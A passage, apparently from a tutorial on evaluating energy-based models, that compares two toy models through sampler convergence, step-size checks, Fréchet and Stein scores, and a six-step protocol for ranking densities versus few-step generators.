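| B | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −1.44 |

After four steps, model B has the smaller energy gap, and its samples from noise have nearly the right variance. But its two groups of chains still give different results, so we can't infer much about p from them. By step 20 the two groups match, and the gap has widened to −1.44. Since the chains have now settled, the gap must come from the model, which is concentrated too tightly in the low-energy region.

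### A protocol for two energy-based models

The same two models can illustrate a complete comparison:

1. **Choose the target.** Decide whether the comparison is about p, or about samples produced within a fixed budget, here four steps. Set aside some real data for tuning and some for the final scores.
2. **Check convergence, if the target is p.** Match the noise to the step size and run chains from noise and from data until they agree. By step 100, the variances have settled at 1.03 for A and 0.28 for B.
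3. **Check the step size.** Halve η and divide σ by √2, which keeps the temperature at 1. The variances become 1.01 and 0.26, so the error from large steps is small.
4. **Compare the densities.** With the original step size, the Fréchet distances to the data are 0.0002 for A and 0.22 for B. Confirm the order with a measure that needs no samples, such as the Stein discrepancy, which is 0 for A and 9 for B.
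5. **Tune each sampler, if the target is q.** Give both models the same four steps and the same number of trial settings. Model A can match the data's variance exactly with η = 0.4 and T = 0.76, and model B with η ≈ 0.046 and T = 1. They tie as four-step generators, although only A has the right density.
6. **Report everything.** Publish the settings, the number of trials and the scores at neighbouring settings, so that readers can see how much the order depends on the tuning.

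With photographs, the second step will often fail because chains started from noise and chains started from data stay in different modes. When it does, the evaluator can still compare the models as generators but can't use the sample scores to rank their densities.
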